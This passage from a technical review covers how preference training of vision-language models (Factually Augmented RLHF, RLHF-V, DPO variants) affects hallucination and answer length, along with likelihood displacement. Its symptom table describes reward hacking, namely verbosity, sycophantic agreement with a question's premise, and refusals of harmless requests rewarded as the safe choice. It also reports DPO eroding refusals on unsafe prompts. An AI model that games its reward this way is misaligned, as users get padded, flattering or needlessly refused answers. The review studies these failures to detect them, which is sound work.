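The team's remedy, Factually Augmented RLHF, kept the same 10,000 labels but gave the reward model a written account of the image along with the image, question and answer. This text consisted of five human-written captions from the COCO image collection for most questions, and three human explanations of the correct answer for questions from the A-OKVQA dataset. The reward model had the text both while it learned from the preference pairs and while it scored the policy. If the policy mentions a rider and none of the five captions does, the reward model has evidence that the rider may be invented, even when it can't make out the scene from the image.

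The reward also included two rule-based terms. The first gave 2 points for a correct response and none for a wrong one on questions with a known answer, such as yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The second was the response's length in tokens, divided by the 896-token maximum and multiplied by a coefficient that varied with the type of question. A hundred extra tokens lowered the reward by about 1.1 points on general questions and 4.5 points on requests for a detailed description, but raised it by about 0.3 points on complex reasoning questions, where the coefficient was positive. Incomplete answers lost 8 points.

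With the remedy, the model's score reached 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench, rose to 2.1 on MMHal-Bench, and recovered to 51.4 on MMBench, slightly below its level before RLHF. The same training raised the MMBench score of a larger policy, with 13 billion parameters, from 57.5 to 60.1, so the loss of general ability may be partly due to small model size.

Ratings on MMHal-Bench rose, but the share of answers with a hallucination did not fall. For the 7B policy it went from 67% after supervised fine-tuning to 68% after the remedied training, and for the 13B policy from 55% to 57%, differences of one or two answers out of 96. GPT-4's ratings also reflect how informative an answer is, so the gain must come mostly from answers that GPT-4 judged more informative. The 7B policy gained most on questions that compare objects. Its rating fell slightly on questions about things that aren't in the picture, like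 the missing motorcycle rider, although the 13B policy improved on those.

The 7B policy's POPE score fell from 82.7 to 81.5 because the policy answered "yes" less often after preference training (41.8% of questions, down from 47.1%). Its average accuracy hardly changed (83.1% before and 82.9% after), but POPE's headline score is F1, which depends partly on how many of the objects present the model confirms, so answering "no" more often lowers it.

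LLaVA-RLHF's answer about the motorcycle photo shows the same caution in prose. Earlier versions had guessed the rider's gender in eleven words. LLaVA-RLHF used about 80 to answer that there was too little information to determine it, list the possibilities, and warn against making assumptions about people from their appearance. Sun and colleagues present this as an example of reduced hallucination, and the answer does avoid guessing. But it refers to "the rider" throughout and never says plainly that nobody is on the motorcycle.

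The remedy recovered most of the lost general ability and improved the hallucination score, even though the labels still covered whole answers. This suggests that coarse labels alone did not cause the degradation, and it fits the explanation that the reward model lacked the information to detect some errors.

The team did not test the captions, the bonus for correct answers and the length term separately, so it is unknown how much the captions helped. The bonus alone might explain the recovery on MMBench, since both involve multiple-choice questions. The length term could also have contributed, since the 7B policy's largest gain on LLaVA-Bench, from 95.0 to 109.5, came on complex reasoning questions, where longer answers received higher rewards. The team also did not train a policy on finer labels, so the study can't show whether those would have worked better.

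Another experiment suggests that the augmented reward model was still weak at judging responses. The team used it to filter LLaVA's supervised data and fine-tuned new models on what remained. These models scored between 81.2 and 81.8 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 81.0 for the unfiltered data, and results on the other benchmarks barely changed.

### Training on length alone

The best evidence that length can account for much of what RLHF achieves comes from text-only models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions and answers) and RLCD (dialogue). On WebGPT, PPO increased the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230.

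Comparing answers of similar length from before and after PPO showed how much of the higher reward was due to length. On WebGPT, the gain among answers of similar length was only 2% of the total gain. It was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the answers were already near the length limit before training and could not grow much.

They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

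$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. The reward is 1 for an answer of exactly that length and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. Simulated annotators, which were language models prompted to choose between two answers, compared each trained model with the supervised model it had started from:

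| Dataset | Wins with the learned reward | Wins with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

To check whether the simulated annotators simply favoured long answers, Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so length alone doesn't explain the wins. They suggest that the penalty for diverging from the reference model prevents mindless repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with descriptive content. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

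The near-tie may not carry over to images, because the extra sentences in a longer description have to come from the image, while a longer reply to a general question can draw on anything the model knows.

The datasets favoured long answers only mildly. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models had low confidence on most pairs and high confidence on a minority in which the longer answer usually won. Their most confident mistakes were on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer.

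Balancing the data so that long answers won as often as short ones had mixed results. On Stack, answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148, and the simulated annotators preferred them to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only to 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

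More recent text models gain something besides length. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with GRPO and a learned reward model. It beat the supervised model in 82.2% of comparisons. A statistical correction for length lowered that to 72.7%, so length explained less than half of the advantage.

Some reward models prefer concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five text reward models on school mathematics problems, varying whether the correct solution was concise or verbose. An older DeBERTa-based model picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The four newer models did better when it was concise. One of them, a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI, picked it 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose. Training a policy against such a model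 on similar problems would encourage it to leave out explanations.

### Length under DPO and GRPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can learn the same correlation directly from the preference pairs. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained text models on MultiPref, a human-annotated dataset. After DPO, the half-billion-parameter model's answers were 96 tokens longer than the reference model's, and the eight-billion-parameter model's were 68 tokens longer. A published variant that penalises length removed 77% to 89% of the increase, but the policy then favoured the shorter answer in pairs where length was at issue. The results were also hard to evaluate because the AI judge ranked the eight-billion-parameter models in order of answer length.

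Researchers disagree about what causes the long answers. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) traces them to preference data in which longer answers tend to win, and notes that other studies partly blame DPO's optimisation itself. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way the loss could contribute. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it grows with length. If the policy raises the log-probability of each token by 0.05, a 50-token answer gains 2.5 in total and a 200-token answer gains 10. The longer answer contributes four times as much to the margin that DPO tries to widen, although each token's log-probability rose by the same amount.

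GRPO can lengthen answers even when the score is perfectly accurate. The original algorithm averages the update over each answer's tokens, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.02 per token if it has 50 tokens and −0.005 if it has 200. This weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, and it also gives short correct answers more credit per token. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes this argument and reports that, in its text experiments, training on incorrect answers contributed significantly to the growth in length, which people sometimes take as a sign that a model is learning to reason.

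Preference training can also make answers too short. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which aimed to teach a text model new facts, the preferred answers followed a short template, and many rejected ones were long and correct. Standard DPO cut the output to about 15 words, removing the reasons along with the errors. Three related training methods cut it to two words, the bare answer. The paper's own correction made answers too long. They averaged 200 words at the best checkpoint and 382 at the last, and between 3% and 14% of them exceeded 1,000 words. In a sample of 300 such answers on one test, 95% of the sentences repeated one or two others.

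All of these length figures come from text-only models. For vision-language models, Sun and colleagues observed that answers grew longer but gave no numbers. Huang and colleagues compared several preference-training methods and report that average answer lengths stayed comparable across the models. DPO on images therefore needn't produce long answers, and whether answers get longer or shorter probably depends on the dataset's preferred answers.

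### Likelihood displacement

Another weakness of DPO, unrelated to surface features, is that its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely.

Suppose the preferred description of the motorcycle starts with a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one with −42, and training lowers them to −44 and −60. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.22, even though the policy is now about 55 times less likely to write the preferred description. The lost probability has gone to other answers, and the preference pair contains no information about their quality.

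Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, say likelihood displacement occurs when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment trained text models on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell at worst from 0.85 to 0.01 (averaged over ten runs), and that of "Yes" rose sharply. This happens because raising the probability of one word and lowering that of the other moves the model in the direction of the difference between the vectors that represent them. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so the shared part cancels, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated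 word or even an opposite one.

For longer answers they derive a score that predicts how much displacement a pair will cause. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the internal vectors that the model computes before each token of the preferred answer, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

Roughly, the first term measures how much training against the rejected answer also lowers the preferred answer's probability. The second measures how much training toward the preferred answer raises that probability. When Razin and colleagues trained on groups of pairs with increasing scores, the preferred answers gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups, then lost progressively more as scores rose.

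The number of edits between the two answers did not predict displacement. This is somewhat reassuring for pairs in which a person has corrected a few words, since a small edit isn't dangerous in itself. However, length matters again, because the rejected answer was often longer in high-scoring pairs. Pairs in which a short, faithful description is preferred to a long one with hallucinations fit this pattern, although this work did not test such pairs.

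Razin and colleagues used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on unsafe prompts, with a refusal always as the preferred answer. The model's refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so making the rejected one less likely also made similar refusals less likely. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the decline. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves models in ordinary use, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless. *DPO-Shift* (2025), which also studied text models, found that the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected answers fell on test data too.

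Huang and colleagues tracked the implicit rewards of InternVL3, an open family of vision-language models, during DPO on about 320,000 preference pairs. The reward of the preferred answers rose at first and later declined to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. Huang and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, but a positive implicit reward means that the trained model still assigns the preferred answers a higher probability than the starting model did. The preferred answers lost only part of an earlier gain, which does not meet Razin and colleagues' definition of the term.

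DPO lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's POPE score from 88.5 to 86.9, while its instruction-following score rose from 0.48 to 0.50. Huang and colleagues' method, which reduces the push against the rejected answer once the margin is large enough, kept the preferred reward near +10 and brought POPE to 89.2. This fits their theory that the model becomes less accurate about visual details when training lowers the probability of words that both answers share, but it doesn't prove it, because the method also changes how the target margin depends on length. The preference data are private and the researchers were testing their own method, so the result needs replication on public data.

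### Symptoms a reader can look for

Wang and colleagues group verbosity, flattery and formatting tricks together as exploitation of surface features, which they consider the most common form of reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds hacks that concern a model's decision or its use of evidence. A person can find signs of many of these hacks by reading the model's outputs. It is most useful to compare those outputs with the starting model's answers to the same images, because some models were already wordy or evasive before preference training. The evidence above for missing reasons, endless repetition and reversed behaviour comes only from text models.

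| What the output looks like | What the training signal favours | How to notice it in transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Long descriptions that end in mood, speculation or general remarks | Length | Cover the image and mark the sentences that someone could have written without it. Their share grows during training. |
| Confident details that suit the scene but are not in it | Specific, fluent text that the reward model cannot check | Check the last third of each description against the image, object by object. |
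| Long explanations of why the question has no certain answer | Avoiding false claims, with little cost for leaving out true ones | Ask about things that are plainly visible. On yes/no questions, count how often the answer is "no". |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Refusal as the safe choice | Collect the refusals and look for anything in the image or question that would justify them. |
| The same opening, headings or closing offer in every answer | Phrases or formatting common in preferred answers | Read twenty answers to unrelated images side by side. |
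| Agreement with whatever the question assumes | Answers that please the person or model judging them | Ask about the same image twice with opposite assumptions, such as "Why is she smiling?" and "Why is she frowning?" |
| A bare answer without reasons | Brevity, from short preferred answers or a length penalty | Look for explanations that the starting model gave and the trained model leaves out. |
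| One or two sentences repeated until the length limit | Long-winded style, after too strong a correction for brevity | Sort the answers by length and read the longest first. |
| Behaviour opposite to what the preferred answers showed | Only the gap between two answers, as in likelihood displacement | Compare new answers with both answers in the training pair. If they resemble neither, check whether the preferred answer has become less likely. |

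## Training on human corrections of the faulty words

Rewriting the faulty words is the most direct way to show a model which ones were wrong. In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had annotators correct a model's hallucinations, then trained the model to prefer each corrected answer to the original.

### How RLHF-V collects corrections

Yu and colleagues used Muffin, an open vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,400 prompts, some from an existing training set and some image-description requests that GPT-4 had written. Annotators compared each answer with the image and rewrote only the hallucinated segments. The edited version became the preferred answer and the original became the rejected one.

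Suppose Muffin generates "A motorcycle stands at the roadside. A woman is riding it. The sky is clear." The annotator changes only "A woman" to "Nobody" and doesn't have to rank two flawed answers. Because the original and corrected versions are otherwise identical, the pair contains little noise or shallow bias.

The edited answers average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Errors about objects account for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes such as colour for 10.0%, actions for 5.3% and other errors for 6.8%.

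Yu and colleagues also changed the training before the corrections. They fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about images, answered by people, to counteract errors it had learned from machine-written training text. They also stopped randomly cropping the training images, because a crop can cut out an object that the accompanying text mentions.

### The dense DPO loss

Yu and colleagues replace DPO's plain sum of token log-probabilities with a weighted average, in which corrected tokens count for more:

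$$s_\pi(y) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in U}\log \pi(y_t\mid I,x,y_{<t}) \;+\; \gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log \pi(y_t\mid I,x,y_{<t})\Big], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma|C|$$

$U$ is the set of unchanged tokens, and $C$ is the set of tokens in the corrected segments, meaning the new words in the preferred answer and the faulty words in the rejected one. The weight $\gamma$ is 5. The normaliser $N$ is meant to stop longer answers from getting higher scores. The DPO loss uses $s_\pi(y)$ in place of $\log\pi(y\mid I,x)$ for both the policy and the reference model, with $\beta = 0.5$, and is otherwise unchanged. The method is called dense direct preference optimization. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

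In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 5 corrected ones, the corrected tokens make up 5/65 = 7.7% of the score if all tokens are weighted equally. With $\gamma = 5$, the normaliser is 60 + 25 = 85 and their share is 25/85 = 29.4%.

### How much the pairs focus the update by themselves

The weighting is less important than these shares make it look. Under plain DPO, the words that are the same in both answers before the first correction cancel exactly, so in the motorcycle pair the training signal falls on "Nobody" and "A woman" even without weighting.

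Text after a correction doesn't cancel exactly. "The sky is clear" follows a sentence about an empty motorcycle in one answer and a sentence about a rider in the other, so the model gives it slightly different probabilities. If the rider has little to do with the sky, the two contributions nearly cancel. However, text after the first correction can make up most of an answer. When three errors fall at random places, the first comes on average a quarter of the way through.

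The normaliser can disturb the exact cancellation. Under the dense loss, a shared token before the first correction has the coefficient

$$\frac{1}{N_w} - \frac{1}{N_l}$$

where $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the normalisers of the preferred and rejected answers. The coefficient is zero only if the replacement has as many tokens as the words it replaces. Suppose the annotator replaces 5 faulty tokens with 8 correct ones. Then $N_l = 85$, $N_w = 60 + 40 = 100$, and the coefficient is about −0.0018. Training pushes every shared token before the correction down a little, whether it is true or false. Each new token gets +0.05, which is 28 times as much, but 40 shared tokens together receive a push of 0.07, compared with 0.40 for the 8 new ones. A replacement shorter than the original has the opposite effect and pushes the shared text up.

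*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), which concerns text models, presents an alternative DPO loss that avoids the problem. It treats everything before the error as part of the prompt and compares only the original span with its replacement. The loss therefore excludes the shared opening, whatever the lengths, and the text after the edit. The paper itself uses a simpler DPO loss and leaves the comparison to future work.

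### What the corrections achieved

Yu and colleagues report that RLHF-V cut the hallucination rate by 34.8%. That figure covers only hallucinated objects in their human evaluation, where annotators checked 146 answers, some long descriptions and some replies to short questions. The share of answers with a hallucination of any type fell by 25.7%, from 74.7% to 55.5%. Their ablation shows where the reduction came from:

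| Share of answers with a hallucination (%) | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2, no corrections | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Corrections with plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| Corrections with dense DPO | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

Half of the overall reduction came before the model was trained on any corrections. VQAv2 brought no improvement on objects, however, so all of the improvement there came with the corrections, and plain DPO achieved all of it. Dense weighting accounts for the last two points overall, or three answers out of 146. It did better than plain DPO on positions and worse on numbers. Such a small overall gain would be expected if the pairs already direct most of the update to the right words.

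On Object HalBench, an automatic test that compares the objects named in a description with those labelled in the image, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, scored 13.6%, but it named 2.1 times as many objects per answer and so had more chances to be wrong. The two models had almost the same share of false object mentions, 7.5% for the trained model and 7.3% for GPT-4V.

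The evidence is mixed on Yu and colleagues' claim that the gain in accuracy did not reduce helpfulness. GPT-4's ratings on LLaVA-Bench rose from 89.3 to 93.1 for conversation but fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning. A separate informativeness score rose from 33.4 to 40.0.

They also tested whether models name objects because the scene suggests them, such as a person in any picture of a street. For the ten most frequent objects in each of four scenes, they compared the hallucination rate within the scene with the rate across all images. On average, the rate within the scene was 1.7 points higher for RLHF-V, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. RLHF-V had apparently come to rely less on which objects usually appear together, at least for common objects.

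To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues trained the same model on 2,200 of the human preference pairs collected for LLaVA-RLHF. RLHF-V reached about the same hallucination rate with only 200 corrections. This is the best direct evidence in the paper that corrections work better than whole-answer labels, although the ranked answers came from LLaVA and the corrected ones from Muffin, the model being trained. The source of the answers may matter, since the same corrections reduced LLaVA's hallucination rate much less, by a relative 5.9%.

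### Marking errors without correcting them

A cheaper kind of fine-grained feedback marks the faulty words and leaves them as they are. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, built a dataset of this kind called M-HalDetect. They had InstructBLIP, another open vision-language model, write four descriptions of each of 4,000 photographs. Ten annotators, who first had to reach 85% accuracy in a training course, sorted the parts of each description into four classes:

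- Accurate, for objects, descriptions and relationships that match the image
- Inaccurate, for those that don't, and for implausible interpretations
- Analysis, for subjective comment that the image can't settle, such as remarks on the vibrancy of urban life
- Unsure, as a last resort

Any words the annotators left unmarked counted as accurate.

The dataset has no preference pairs, so Gunjal and colleagues changed the DPO loss to work on one segment at a time. Let $r$ be the log-ratio of the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to a segment, given everything before it. The loss for the segment is

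$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(\beta r) & \text{if it is accurate} \\ -\log\sigma(-\beta r) & \text{if it is inaccurate} \end{cases}$$

Training raises the probability of accurate segments, lowers that of inaccurate ones, and ignores the rest. In a human evaluation on 50 new images, the share of truthful descriptive words rose from 71% to 83% when the model always picked its most likely next word. With random sampling, the share was 75%.

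Treating analysis as an error too backfired, with truthfulness at 70%, and only 58% with random sampling. They suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. Making that sentence less likely also discourages the model from stopping, so it keeps writing after it has run out of visible things to describe.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained reward models on the marks. A version that grouped analysis with accurate statements gave very high scores to subjective comment, so choosing answers by that score would have favoured such comment over description. A version with a separate class for analysis worked better. Generating 64 answers to each prompt and picking the one it scored highest raised truthfulness to 87%, and the same method also improved answers from two other models.

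Yu and colleagues object that marking words as faulty does not show what the model should have written instead. Suppose a picture shows a motorcycle with no rider, and after "A motorcycle stands at the roadside." the model continues with "A woman" 50% of the time, "A man" 30%, "Nobody" 5% and something else 15%. If training on the mark lowers "A woman" to 10% and the alternatives grow in proportion, "A man" rises to 54% and "Nobody" only to 9%, so the model still usually invents a rider. Training on a human correction raises the probability of "Nobody" directly.

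The objection holds for a single error, but M-HalDetect's results show that marks can still reduce hallucination substantially, perhaps because the model learns what to write from accurate segments elsewhere in the data. Neither project compared marks with corrections on the same answers. In the M-HalDetect work, Gunjal and colleagues noticed that descriptions became slightly more generic after training, and their measure is a proportion of the words written, so it does not penalise omissions.

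### Text the policy would not write

Human corrections supply the right words, but the model might never have produced those words itself. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, make this their main criticism of RLHF-V and similar methods. They call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, and off-policy otherwise. An expert's rewrite is often off-policy, unlike the model's own samples.

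Their theoretical argument is that DPO can never learn an answer to which the reference model gives almost no probability, because the Kullback-Leibler penalty for moving away from the reference model grows without limit for any policy that writes it. This conclusion is too strong for small corrections. If the reference model would use the corrected word once in a thousand times, the penalty for always using it is only 0.69 at their $\beta$ of 0.1, and a moderate reward would outweigh that.

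They also argue, more convincingly, that DPO stops learning from such a pair too early. The loss depends on how much the probability has risen relative to the reference model, however low it still is. Suppose three corrected words each go from a probability of 0.01% to 1%. Their log-ratios add up to 13.8. With $\beta = 0.5$, as in RLHF-V, and the rejected answer unchanged, the weight on the next update falls from 0.5 to 0.001. Training on the pair has nearly stopped, even though each corrected word still has a probability of only 1%.

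The normaliser in the dense loss incidentally reduces this effect. With 60 unchanged tokens, $N$ is 75, and the same change leaves the weight at 0.39. But plain DPO did almost as well in the RLHF-V ablation, so early stopping may not have mattered much there.

Yang and colleagues' method, OPA-DPO, makes the corrected text likely before DPO begins. GPT-4V, not a person, revises 4,800 answers sentence by sentence with as few changes as possible. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the revised answers and on reference answers from an existing dataset. The resulting model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with detailed object labels. In the table, coverage is the share of labelled objects that the descriptions mention.

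| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | 7B: answers with hallucinations (%) | 7B: coverage (%) | 13B: answers with hallucinations (%) | 13B: coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected answers | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| DPO without that fine-tuning | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Fine-tuning before DPO roughly halves the rate that DPO reaches alone. That doesn't quite establish the explanation, because fine-tuning on corrected answers helps by itself. For the 7B model, the two separate reductions of 11.5 and 12.1 points add up to almost exactly the combined reduction of 23.1. For the 13B model, the combined reduction is about four points larger than the sum, as the theory predicts. Yang and colleagues have more direct evidence from 200 heavily revised answers. DPO alone hardly changed the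 average log-probability of the revised text, while the full method raised it considerably.

In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,200 corrections written either by GPT-4V or by the model itself, with other models helping it find the errors. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with invented objects fell from 51.4% to 38.4% with GPT-4V's corrections and to 12.2% with the model's own. The cause of this gap is uncertain, because the model's own corrections went through repeated automatic checks and the paper describes no such checks for GPT-4V's. Both correctors also added detail, so these were fuller rewrites than RLHF-V's.

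Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, go further and drop fine-grained labels. They sample several answers from the current policy, use a classifier to judge each whole answer as hallucinated or clean, and pair a clean answer with a hallucinated one. They argue for this partly by proving that a model's dominant hallucination stays more likely than correct alternatives after off-policy training. But the proof excludes the token being trained on, so it doesn't cover the correct word an annotator supplies. Also, the rejected words in a correction pair come from the model, and training directly makes them less likely.

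The criticism therefore applies most strongly to free rewrites by a person or a stronger model, and much less to edits of two or three words. Annotators can limit the problem by making the smallest edit that corrects the error and using the model's own vocabulary. Fine-tuning on the corrected answers before DPO is a precaution that takes little extra effort. Even with both steps, a fixed dataset matches the model's outputs less closely as training changes the model. *OViP* (2025) describes this problem for vision-language models.

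Training on corrections can also make vision-language models repeat themselves, even though the feedback is fine-grained. Yang and colleagues found that without two extra terms in their loss, models tended to repeat their last words or sentence until they reached the length limit. One term penalises the model for making a preferred answer less likely than it was under the reference model. Leaving it out raised the share of repetitive answers on AMBER from 0.6% to 6.7% for the 7B model. Leaving out the other term, which makes the answer depend on the image, raised the share to 15.7%.

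### When to choose corrections

The obvious drawback is cost, because an annotator has to check every claim in an answer, find two or three errors and write replacements. Yu and colleagues don't report how long this takes. If 200 corrections improve a model as much as 2,200 rankings, as their comparison suggests, a correction is worth buying as long as it costs less than 11 rankings. Sun and colleagues paid about 30 cents per ranking, so the limit would be around $3.30. That figure is a guess, since it rests on one comparison with a small test set.

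Correcting an error also takes more skill than marking it. An annotator may see that a description names the wrong breed of dog without knowing the right one. If they guess wrong, they put a new hallucination into the preferred answer, and training reinforces it. Stronger models can make the same mistake, and Yang and colleagues show an example in which GPT-4V's feedback contains hallucinations.

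Some images are ambiguous to everyone, such as those showing a blurred sign or a figure half hidden behind a car. An annotator correcting a claim about such an image must commit to an answer, delete the claim or write a hedge, and the model will learn whichever of these becomes the annotators' habit. Marking faulty words handles ambiguity better because a label can record doubt, as the Unsure class in M-HalDetect does. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) provides 150,000 samples with token-level labels, designed for training detectors that give a degree of confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

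When a question has a false premise, the annotator has to replace the whole answer. If the user asks what the motorcycle rider is wearing in a picture with no rider, and the model describes a red jacket, changing the colour won't help. Yang and colleagues give several examples, including a question about a girl's outfit in a picture of a basketball. DPO on corrections generally left the absurd answers unchanged, and fine-tuning alone sometimes failed too. Combining them taught the model to reject the premise, though only in a handful of published examples.

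The most serious gap is that correcting the existing words doesn't train the model to mention what it left out, such as the traffic light. Deleting a doubtful phrase is often the quickest correction, so the preferred answers can become systematically shorter or vaguer, which gives the pairs a shallow bias after all. The falls in coverage in the table above fit this pattern. In the same paper's comparison of methods, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on RLHF-V's 1,400 corrections mentions 46.1% of the labelled objects, compared with 51.9% for LLaVA-1.5 of the same size.

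Annotators can add what is missing, and some later methods include this step. OPA-DPO's instructions to GPT-4V include a field for essential information that the answer left out. Lim and colleagues have the model add details to each corrected answer and check those details. In their experiment, the 7B model's coverage still fell from 50.5% to 40.8%.

Adding too much is also risky. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long descriptions written by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% back up to 75.3%. They conclude that the descriptions trained the model to give more detail than it could recognise. Additions are therefore safest when they describe things the model can already recognise, which an annotator can check by asking the model about them directly.

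## Using AI models to label errors and build preference pairs

Human corrections are expensive, so since 2024 several projects have used AI models instead. In some, models find and rewrite the errors in an answer, much as RLHF-V's annotators did. In others, models check the claims in several answers, and the answer with the fewest errors becomes the preferred one. Both approaches produce preference pairs for DPO. A related method, FGAIF, uses AI labels to train reward models for reinforcement learning.

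### Detecting errors and rewriting them

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, used GPT-4 and GPT-4V to label a model's own answers sentence by sentence. GPT-4 labelled detailed descriptions of images from Visual Genome, using the dataset's human annotations of objects, attributes and spatial relationships, which it received as text. For answers to questions that require reasoning about an image, GPT-4V received the image itself.

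Each label gives the type of error (object, attribute or relationship), its severity, and a reason for both. An error scores 1 point if it concerns a minor detail, 2 if it is noticeable but leaves the scene understandable, and 3 if it changes the reader's understanding of the scene, as an invented rider would. Correct sentences score 0.

Xiao and colleagues then trained an open model, InternVL-Chat-Plus, to produce the same labels more cheaply. This detector labels new answers, and LLaVA-1.5-13B uses the labels to rewrite each answer. The rewritten version becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. By their estimate, 16,000 pairs cost $600 with the detector, $1,600 with GPT-4V as the annotator and $4,800 with human annotators. They may have trained on fewer pairs, since they report results at 8,000 and *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*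 (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the number as 6,000.

On MHaluBench, a public test of hallucination detection, the detector judged 86.9% of segments correctly, compared with 84.6% for GPT-4V combined with visual tools. On the team's hand-labelled set, it was right 87.3% of the time about whether a segment was hallucinated and 74.3% of the time about the type of error. GPT-4V, prompted with two examples, reached only 63.3% and 40.6%. GPT-4V caught almost every hallucination but also flagged most of the accurate segments. The detector may have outperformed GPT-4V, one of its teachers, because GPT-4 had the Visual Genome annotations when it wrote the training labels.

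### Weighting the loss by severity

The training method, hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO), averages the severity scores $s_j$ over the $T$ sentences of the rejected answer and puts the average into the DPO loss. For one pair, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - \bar S\,h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \bar S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} s_j$$

Here $y_w$ is the rewritten answer, $y_l$ is the original, and $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, as before. Xiao and colleagues average the scores so that long answers don't get larger weights just for being long.

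Because the average includes the correct sentences, it can fall below 1. One major error in a ten-sentence description gives $\bar S = 0.3$, and training then pushes the rejected answer down less than plain DPO would. In plain DPO, the updates from text that both answers share before the first correction cancel, but the weight makes each of these tokens' coefficients proportional to $1-\bar S$. Training therefore pushes a true opening sentence in the shared text down when $\bar S = 2$ and up when $\bar S = 0.3$.

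The results for LLaVA-1.5 suggest that the weight matters much less than the pairs:

| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | Object HalBench: descriptions with invented objects (%) | AMBER: answers with hallucinations (%) | AMBER: coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| Rewriting without the detector | 42.1 | 32.4 | 52.1 |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0 | 27.3 | 53.6 |
| Detect and rewrite, plain DPO | 6.7 | 15.5 | 47.8 |
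| Detect and rewrite, HSA-DPO | 5.3 | 13.4 | 47.3 |

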